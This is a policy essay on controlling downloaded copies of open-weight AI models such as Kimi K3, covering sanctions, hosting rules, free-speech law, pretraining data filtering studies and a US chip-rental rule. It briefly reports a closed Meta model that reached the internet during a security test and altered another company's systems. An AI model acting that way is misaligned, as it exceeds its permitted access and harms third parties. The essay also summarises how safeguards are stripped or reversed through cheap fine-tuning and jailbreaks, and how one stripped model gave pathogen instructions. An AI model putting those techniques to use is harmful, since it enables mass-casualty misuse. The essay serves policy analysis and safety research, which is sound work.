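| 19 November | The Commerce Department repeals its unused control on closed weights |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had copied Fable's abilities on an industrial scale and used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. American firms need a licence to export certain goods and technology to foreign parties on that list. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the administration was also considering an executive order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

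Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. According to *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the Drupal software project, Dario Amodei denied this and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He did support compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

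Some of the threatened measures would not have affected the copies. Stout points out that an Entity List designation restricts what Americans may send to Moonshot but leaves them free to download its models. He adds that the government's complaint was about fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, neither of which depends on whether Moonshot publishes its weights. A listing might still have made it harder for Moonshot to build a successor.

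The US government had not carried out the main threats by the autumn. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found no such listing by mid-October and described a response based on government purchasing bans and technical defences against distillation. No order on hosting has become public in the weeks since.

The new federal review of advanced models, which grew out of an executive order President Trump signed in June, is voluntary and gives officials 30 days with a model before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the review's framework covers closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The next day, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told companies the review might later include open models. By 13 October the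 government had not published the framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. No decision to include open-weight models is publicly known.

### Before the weights are public

Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before it published the weights. During that period it was probably the only holder of the weights, apart from any cloud company that ran the model for it, so a decision not to publish could have kept every copy governed. Bessent made his threat midway through that period, and Moonshot published anyway.

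Only the Chinese government could have forbidden Chinese developers from releasing their models' weights. Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of its developers' most advanced models. If it adopts them, it will do so for its own reasons, but the controls would reduce the supply of new copies far more than any American rule would.

An American review before publication would cover American developers such as Meta and Nvidia. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses two versions of one Meta model to illustrate the gap left by the present review's exemption of open-weight models. The closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Exempting that version makes little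 sense because Meta could never take it back, whereas a developer can still switch off a hosted model if a review misses something.

A reviewer deciding whether to allow publication of an open model would mainly want to know what it can do without safeguards. Opponents argue that such a review is pointless because users can remove the safeguards in minutes. That is a good objection to testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but it doesn't apply to testing the model's capabilities with the safeguards removed.

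The drawbacks depend on how often the government blocks a release. The Drupal founder would block one only if the model would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and if blocking it would reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country. The second condition is hard to meet while Chinese developers publish models of similar strength. If the government blocks an American release then, American researchers and small companies lose a model and dangerous users switch to a Chinese one.

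MacCarthy proposes making safety testing a condition of access to the US market for all models, which would also give China a reason to cooperate. Moonshot could lose US sales under this rule, since it sells access to K3 through its own API, and its API revenue has reportedly tripled since the release. But a developer that only gives its weights away has no sales for the United States to cut off.

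### Download sites

A rule for download sites would mostly apply to Hugging Face. American courts have jurisdiction over Hugging Face, GitHub and the large cloud companies, and each company could delete a named file within hours. MacCarthy relies on this when he rejects the claim that a ban would be unenforceable.

Copies on BitTorrent, private disks and ModelScope, a site similar to Hugging Face that Alibaba runs in China, would be unaffected. The rest might move quickly, since image models that Civitai restricted appeared on another site the next day. New users would have more trouble finding a trustworthy copy, and some would give up, but someone who already knew where to look would be delayed by perhaps an hour.

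The rule would also have to define a Chinese model. DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers and published it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove Chinese censorship and published that too. A ban on models from Chinese developers would delete DeepSeek's version of Llama and leave Perplexity's version of R1, while a ban on anything descended from Chinese weights would do the opposite. Merged models would be even harder to classify. Sharma notes that Southeast Asia's leading regional models deliberately draw on both American and Chinese bases.

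A host would have to sort its whole catalogue on this basis, relying largely on what uploaders wrote about their models. If it were liable for mistakes, it would probably delete anything doubtful, including harmless derivatives and the models that safety researchers study. A rule naming a few specific models that had failed a test would require much less sorting and lead to fewer needless deletions, though hosts could miss altered copies uploaded under new names.

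Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. The purchase gives the US government no new legal power, because Hugging Face is already an American company, but it may change how Hugging Face responds to pressure. Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's permission to export its best chips, which gives officials an informal way to press for a model's deletion. But Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep open models available, because people who run them on their own machines need chips.

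Nvidia has also shown that it can lobby hard. MacCarthy credits it with leading the campaign that helped keep open models out of the federal review, and Mitchell reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the Commerce Secretary and Bessent within one week. Although Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026), his successor has the same interests.

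### Clouds that run models

Far fewer people can run K3 than can store it. Its weights take up 1.56 TB, and one of Nvidia's H200 chips has 141 GB of memory, so holding them takes at least 12 chips. H200s usually come eight to a server, so that means two servers. Four desktop Macs of the kind that ran Kimi K2 Thinking could also hold the weights, and would cost about $38,000 at Apple's 2025 price. Most users will find it easier to use K3 through a cloud provider.

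A cloud company can host a Chinese model in two ways, and a liability rule would work very differently for each. If the company sells access to K3 as a service, it has loaded the weights itself, so it knows what it is running and could stop the same day. If it rents bare servers to a customer who loads the weights, it sees only an encrypted disk and high electricity use. To find K3 there, it would have to inspect its customers' files, and banks and hospitals would leave any cloud that did so. A sensible hosting rule would therefore cover the service and exempt bare rentals, except perhaps where the cloud company had been told what a customer was doing.

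Cloud providers outside the United States would also escape the rule. A customer in Brazil could quickly move from Amazon to Alibaba Cloud, and Alibaba would welcome the business, since it publishes its Qwen models partly to attract such customers. An American customer could do the same unless the rule also covered users.

K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury imposed full financial sanctions on Moonshot, American companies probably could not sign or pay for such an agreement, and the biggest clouds would lose their right to offer the model. Sanctions might affect copies inside the United States in this way, but Moonshot could delete the clause, and smaller hosts would not need an agreement.

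### Government purchasing

Congress has so far acted only on what the government buys and uses. The annual defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and other restrictions cover federal contracts and official devices. These rules are the easiest to comply with because an agency can list its own software and discipline staff who ignore an order.

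Restrictions on government use do not cover private copies, and may miss a few official ones. For example, a contractor's document tool might run on a fine-tuned Qwen model, and the agency would find out only if the contract required the supplier to disclose it.

Replacing a model costs little for now, because it can be as simple as changing an address in a program and testing the results. Sharma contrasts this with the removal of Huawei's telephone equipment from rural American networks, for which Congress first set aside $1.9 billion. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work was still unfinished. Replacing a model becomes more expensive as an organisation fine-tunes it, builds tools around it and trains staff to use it, so the argument for restricting purchases is strongest early on.

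### Businesses and private users

For private businesses, the nearest precedent is the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The ban barred Kaspersky from selling in the United States and, after a few months, from sending updates to existing customers. That worked well against antivirus software, which is of little use without frequent updates. A similar order against Moonshot would close its API to American customers, but a company that had already downloaded K3 could keep using it.

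Only a rule against using the models would stop such a company. A large firm would obey because its lawyers and auditors would insist. A start-up might not, and the government would have trouble noticing, since a finished product need not show which model wrote its answers. The rule would do the most harm to start-ups that obeyed it. They use Chinese models because the models are cheap and can be adapted, and they would have to compete with foreign rivals that could still use them.

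Private individuals are the hardest group to govern. Many open models are much smaller than K3 and run on a good laptop. Congress could make it a crime to possess one, but as with image generators, the law would make criminals of many harmless users, and police would rarely find a copy.

American law does not bind users abroad, though American pressure sometimes influences them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day after objections from Washington. This stopped a government project, but it does not show that anyone in Malaysia deleted DeepSeek's weights.

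### An export control that left published weights alone

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification specifically for model weights, 4E091. The rule required a licence, with exceptions for companies from close allies, to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in California's vetoed bill. Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025).

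Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the control did not cover weights freely available to the public. Export law generally does not apply to published software, and requiring a license to export a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Because open models were only months behind closed ones, a closed model might have become exempt within a year of its launch, depending on how officials compared it with open models.

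4E091 was designed to stop weights from becoming public or reaching a rival, and did not apply once they had. It might have helped prevent a case like the Mistral leak, by making a developer think harder before installing a model for a foreign customer, but it was useless against K3. A companion provision extended it to some weights produced abroad with American technology, but that provision also covered only closed models.

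Classification 4E091 never came into use. In May 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told his officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The classification stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the bureau removed it in a rule mainly about access to chips (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both confirm the removal.

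The repeal probably changes little for the leading closed models. When the Commerce Secretary wanted to restrict Fable 5 in June, he did it by letter under other powers, and he could write to Anthropic or OpenAI again. But he has no one to write to who controls the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict what people publish and read, but whether it covers model weights is unsettled. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that an encryption program's source code was speech, because programmers use code to express ideas to one another, and that the government could not require its author to get a licence before posting it online. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program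 that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that code is speech but let the government restrict what the program did.

Weights look more like the DVD program, because people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. But researchers do study weights and publish altered versions to make a point, as Perplexity did when it removed censorship from R1.

Moonshot's being foreign does not fully answer the objection, because Americans have rights as readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that had the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful.

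A separate obstacle is that the emergency-powers law presidents use for most sanctions exempts "informational materials". Stout notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, as it did in 2024 with a TikTok law that the Supreme Court upheld. Any new law would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

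The best reply to the free-speech objection is to write rules that could survive it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though weights' status under the First Amendment is unclear. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly and, if it wants to forbid something, go to court and prove its case. For weights, this would mean a short deadline for review and a judge's ruling on any refusal. It would rule out orders that take effect at once, like the one against Fable 5.

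Rules on selling a service are easier to defend in court than rules on publishing a file. A court would probably see a limit on a cloud company's paid K3 service as ordinary business regulation. This is another reason to expect hosting rules before any ban on downloads.

### Whether a ban drives use out of sight

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that criminals still obtain, and that confining a dangerous model to the parts of the internet where stolen credit cards are found would deter ordinary users. He accepts that facilities and companies outside American jurisdiction are a gap, and wants to close it through cooperation with China.

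He is right that a ban on downloading would reduce the number of users, because most people will not look for an illegal file and a business cannot build a product on one. But the people who give up may not be the ones who matter. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got instructions. MacCarthy does not say whether they would have worked. If such instructions did work, the main worry would be someone prepared to commit mass murder, and a ban would hardly deter that person.

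A ban would also make the authorities lose some information about users, though how much depends on where people were using the model. They would lose little if downloads moved from Hugging Face to BitTorrent, because Hugging Face barely knows who its downloaders are. But a cloud company knows its customers' names and payment details, and when it runs the model itself, it can screen requests and refuse them. If it had to drop K3, a careful criminal would move to an offshore host that neither identified its customers nor screened their requests.

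The government could instead let American clouds keep offering K3 but require them to verify customers' identities and block dangerous requests. Those customers would then face much the same safeguards as users of a hosted American model. Anyone running K3 on rented bare servers or on four Macs they had bought would still avoid those safeguards.

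## Deep Ignorance: building limits into weights before release

When someone runs Kimi K3 on their own machines, any limit on that copy has to be in the weights. If a developer keeps a dangerous ability out of a model before publishing it, nobody has to track down the copies on BitTorrent or private disks, because every copy starts without that ability.

Developers already build in one kind of limit. Once a model has learned from a vast amount of text, they train it further on examples of refusing harmful requests. This changes how the model answers but leaves most of what it knows in the weights. People have removed refusal training from open models cheaply and often, and hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since August 2025, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

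The alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. The team came mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

### How the filter worked

The researchers had to search hundreds of millions of documents, most of them irrelevant. They designed a filter with two stages:

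1. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on risky biology. A simple program then looked for those terms in every training document and approved any document with fewer than two of them. About 92 percent passed.
2. A small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain material of concern. The filter discarded those that scored above a threshold.

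The second stage uses a classifier because a word list cannot separate a paper on making a virus more infectious from a textbook that mentions pathogens. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train one model.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on the unfiltered data. For another, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a short final phase. A third had the same main phase, but the researchers used the classifier in the final phase, where filtering removed only about 5 percent of documents.

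For comparison, "Deep Ignorance" also tests the unfiltered model with a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains small adapters to scramble the model's internal signals when it reads dangerous text and leave them alone when it reads harmless text. Circuit breaking was among the most durable safeguards that developers can add after training.

### What the filtered models knew and how long it lasted

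The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

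The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version of the test. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no apparent loss outside biology.

The team then trained the filtered models on text about the missing topics for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about one part in 1,800 of the original training. The models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

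| Safeguard | Further training on unrelated text | Further training on the missing topics | Relevant text supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Fails quickly | Fails early | Mostly holds |
| Filtering | Holds | Weakens slowly | Fails |

Circuit breaking can fail when a model is fine-tuned on unrelated text. Companies routinely adapt open models to their own documents, so they could disable it without meaning to.

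The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that errors would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This did not work, and the invented documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models familiar with the vocabulary.

### Text the model reads while running

The last column of the table shows the most serious limit that O'Brien and colleagues found. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models lacked the relevant knowledge, but they answered well when given the abstract because they could still understand it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together.

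In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* partly discounted this problem, arguing that anyone who can find the dangerous text can read it without a model's help. Its lead author has since changed his mind. O'Brien (2026) wrote that he had been thinking of the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to program, but AI agents that automate his experiments now help him a great deal. Similarly, someone who already has the right papers could gain a lot from a model that can work through them. He worries that *Deep Ignorance* "painted a too rosy picture" and now calls filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight models.

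His correction seems right, and it matters more as models get better at working from long documents. Readers of his posts have raised the related objection that a model that understands chemistry well enough might work out what the filter removed. Tests on a model with 6.9 billion parameters cannot settle whether a much larger one could do this, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters.

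### What it costs to put the knowledge back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the longest training runs used to attack the Deep Ignorance models took about 10 hours on a single chip, or $50. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. That is probably a little low, because the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one when those runs ended, but almost anyone could afford even ten times as much. The filtering took 2,880 chip-hours, or about $11,500 at $4 an hour.

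O'Brien and colleagues hope instead that attackers will struggle to get the data. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, so they think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good training text. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than the harmless substitute they used. They concede that nobody knows how good the text would have to be.

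Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the filtered data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict things such as the effects of mutations. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. The larger ones became clearly worse at predictions about viruses but stayed about as good at other predictions. Further training on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model. These tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm, but they suggest that filtering remains effective only while the missing data is scarce. The researchers propose also controlling access to the data or the models.

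However hard it is to restore the knowledge, only one person has to do it. That person could publish the result as another derivative, and everyone else could download it.

### Later experiments

Other teams have confirmed that filtering reduces harmful knowledge in models that nobody has tampered with. In August 2025 Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 percent, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

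Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. A document-level filter must keep or remove an entire article about farming, even if only two sentences concern infection. They used medicine as a stand-in because the models they were able to train were too weak to show dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must understand a danger to recognise it.

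In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training against the unwanted knowledge. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the discarded medical documents. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with one trained on unfiltered text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

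That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 16 books. The result looks far weaker than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two studies stopped counting at different points. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once the model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered one did, which is probably easier than answering expert questions. Their models had also had much less training beforehand.

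A developer may be reluctant to filter its training data because trusted customers, such as vaccine researchers, need the knowledge that filtering removes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the network learns from them only some of the time. If the developer later deletes the module, the remaining model performs much like one trained on filtered data. The developer could therefore publish the weights without the virology module and keep the full version on its own servers. The researchers tested whether further training could restore the deleted knowledge, but used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that a better-equipped attacker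 would recover some of it.

### Open releases that used filtering

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss with filters reused from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They found no clear difference in the models' biology ability. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the details of a filter may decide whether it works, and criticizes developers for often not publishing how much they removed.

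Before deciding to publish, OpenAI trained its own worst-case versions of gpt-oss rather than relying on the filter. It assumed an attacker might have over $1 million to spend on computing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even these versions did not reach the company's "High" level of biological or cyber ability. The test was sensible, but it justified the release on the grounds that the model was not very capable, and that argument will not hold for much stronger models.

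Some developers of biological models have filtered their training data more strictly. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Another team later restored some of the sensitive abilities by training the model on such genomes.

Moonshot may be the most important adopter. According to O'Brien, the company says it filtered the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and he cites a Reuters headline about curbs on the model's hacking ability. The results come from Moonshot's private tests, and O'Brien found them weak. Outsiders can't check them properly until they have the weights.

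### Where filtering comes too late or does not fit

Training K3.1 on filtered data would not change existing copies of K3. Filtering also cannot remove knowledge from a finished model, because that knowledge is already spread through its weights. A developer has to decide whether to filter the data before the main training begins, possibly months before anyone knows how dangerous the model will be. If it changes its mind, it has to pay for the training again.

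A government that controls an American developer could order it to filter the training data for its next open model. That would be more useful than sending takedown notices after release, but, as with rules on who may publish weights, an attacker can choose whichever open model was filtered least.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not reliably for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that researchers have not established which training material produces which abilities, so a developer may not know what to remove.

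Programming is the hardest case. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether filtering can separate the skills for attacking software from those for defending it, since they are much the same. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects, but they isolated only research papers on it. The shared part of the model still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Such a model may know less about published attacks and still be able to find a flaw in a program. In the Fable 5 jailbreak, by Anthropic's account, the model was asked only to find and fix flaws, which is work that programmers also pay for.

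## The US chip rule of November 2026: governing copies through hardware

A stolen or downloaded copy of a model cannot run until someone loads its weights onto chips. Whoever governs the chips might therefore limit what ungoverned copies can do without finding the copies themselves. Chips are much easier to control than weights. A chip for an AI data centre costs tens of thousands of dollars, only a few companies make the best ones, and nobody can duplicate one over a network. Large numbers of them need buildings, power and cooling, which are hard to hide.

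Whoever took over a developer would control only that developer's chips. Governing other chips requires authority over chip makers, exporters and data centres. The US Commerce Department used that kind of authority on 16 November 2026, when its Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule on renting advanced chips to companies from China and other restricted countries.

According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for the companies it targets to "train advanced SI models" on American chips. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The department did not design the rule to deal with ungoverned copies, but it still applies to chips after delivery and depends on who is using them, so it gives some idea of what a similar rule aimed at copies could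 achieve.

### Who needs a licence

Since October 2022 the United States has stopped Chinese companies from buying its best chips, but they could still rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours bought the chips and served Chinese customers over the network. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

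Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million units of computing, measured as total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group of 22 that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, a Chinese company, would therefore be restricted.

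Several provisions affect the data centres directly:

- A centre that already provides this much computing to restricted companies has 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. That gives it until 17 February 2027.
- If a centre starts doing so later, using chips it already has, it needs authorisation for the change. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export.
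- The supplier must find out how the centre checks its customers' ownership. If the centre can't or won't give enough information, the supplier is presumed to know about a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight.
- An intermediary does not get round the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it also covers customers who train or supply models for a restricted company.

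Computing used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users is exempt if the company files a report.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it sent and to whom. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports include the final users, the number of chips and their TPP. The government will learn from them where many new chips are, but nobody keeps such a record for published weights.

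The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 raised the question of whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it, and renting a chip without receiving it raises a similar one. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such rentals. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026. WilmerHale observes that the bureau apparently thought it needed the law then, and has now acted without it.

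The bureau also claims that a 2023 rule against supplying chips "for an entity" in China already covered some of these rentals, and it invites companies that broke that rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim as describing a ban that had existed all along without anyone noticing.

### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for AI, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

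1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, rounds this to about 750. The H200 has the same speed and more memory, so the figure applies to both. The threshold is about 330 chips for the B200, which is newer and faster.

A cluster of 750 H100s is too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. At 40 percent of their top speed, the chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's vetoed bill. But they could train an older model or one that needs less computation. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, published in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 750 chips.

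Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 500 GB. Eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each hold 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for the text the model is working on. Eight chips are about 1 percent of 750.

| Task | Chips needed | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of a trillion-parameter model | 8 H100s | 1 percent |
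| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 16 H200s | 2 percent |
| Run 1,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model | 8,000 H100s | About 11 times |
| Train a model with 10^26 calculations in 100 days | About 29,000 H100s | About 39 times |

A data centre could therefore run more than 90 copies of the trillion-parameter model for a Chinese company without a licence. The company might run many more by renting from several data centres. The rule adds up the chips at "linked" sites, meaning sites networked to work as one. Training a single model across several sites requires such links, but separate copies can answer separate users without being linked. Each independent site would therefore seem to have its own allowance of 12 million.

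The rule also doesn't apply to most people who might hold an ungoverned copy. A Brazilian gang could rent 8 or 8,000 chips to run a stolen model, and this rule would not require a licence unless the gang were working for a restricted company. Data centres have to ask who owns a customer, but they don't have to ask which model the customer runs.

### What one copy can do

The two desktop Macs that ran Kimi K2 Thinking produced about 15 tokens a second, or roughly 1.3 million a day. That is about the length of ten books, more than one person could read in a day. A terrorist who wants advice on making a pathogen needs no more than that. An eight-chip server is much faster and can handle many requests at once. If it produced 2,000 tokens a second in total, it could write about 170,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in a day.

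The effect of a thousand such servers depends on the task. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in one of every 1,000 programs it examines, and each program takes an hour. A single copy examining one program at a time would take about six weeks on average to find a flaw, while a thousand copies would find one about every hour, perhaps faster than defenders could repair them. Fraud grows similarly, since each extra copy can talk to more victims.

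Making a pathogen is different because most of the delay comes from laboratory work. Someone waiting for cells to grow gains little from running a thousand copies of a model. Limits on chips are therefore most useful against harms that depend on running many copies, and least useful against a small group that needs expert help once.

They also slow improvement. Someone with eight chips can fine-tune a model with small adapters but not train its successor from scratch.

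### Where people run their own copies

In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a survey of computers running Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models on a user's own computer. Censys scans the internet for devices that respond to outside connections. Over 293 days, the researchers found about 175,000 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News reported that China had the largest share, a little over 30 percent. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity.

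Nearly half the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or call other programs. At least 201 used instructions to make the model drop its safety limits. Most models belonged to the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, usually in versions small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

The survey does not measure how many private copies exist. Ollama normally accepts requests only from its own computer, so a scan finds it only when somebody has opened it to the internet, often by mistake. A careful criminal would never appear in the survey, and neither would most companies and hobbyists. The survey may also have counted some machines several times, because home internet addresses change. It still shows very many small installations, a large number of them in homes and offices where no cloud company could check a customer.

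Such machines are also catching up with data centres. In August 2025 the research firm Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on a single high-end gaming card matched the leading models' scores within 6 to 12 months. The card cost about $2,500 and had 32 GB of memory. If the same delay applied to Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, a model with similar scores would first run on one card between December 2026 and June 2027.

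That estimate probably overstates the small models' abilities, since 32 GB can hold far fewer facts than a terabyte. A small model might match a larger one at school mathematics and still be much worse at laboratory troubleshooting. But even if the true delay is two years, a rule that begins at 750 chips will not affect these users.

### Checking who rents chips

A government worried about single copies could require checks on much smaller rentals. Cloud companies already know how their customers pay, how many chips they use and for how long. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. It is not known to have adopted the proposal. The new rule requires similar checks but focuses on who owns the customer, so it helps little with individuals, who have no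 owner to check.

Customer checks work even if everyone already has the model file, which is a large advantage over a ban on downloading it. They could also make it harder to run thousands of copies anonymously without affecting research on a laptop. Someone trying to hide would have to deceive the cloud company every time they rented more chips, but would need to evade a download ban only once.

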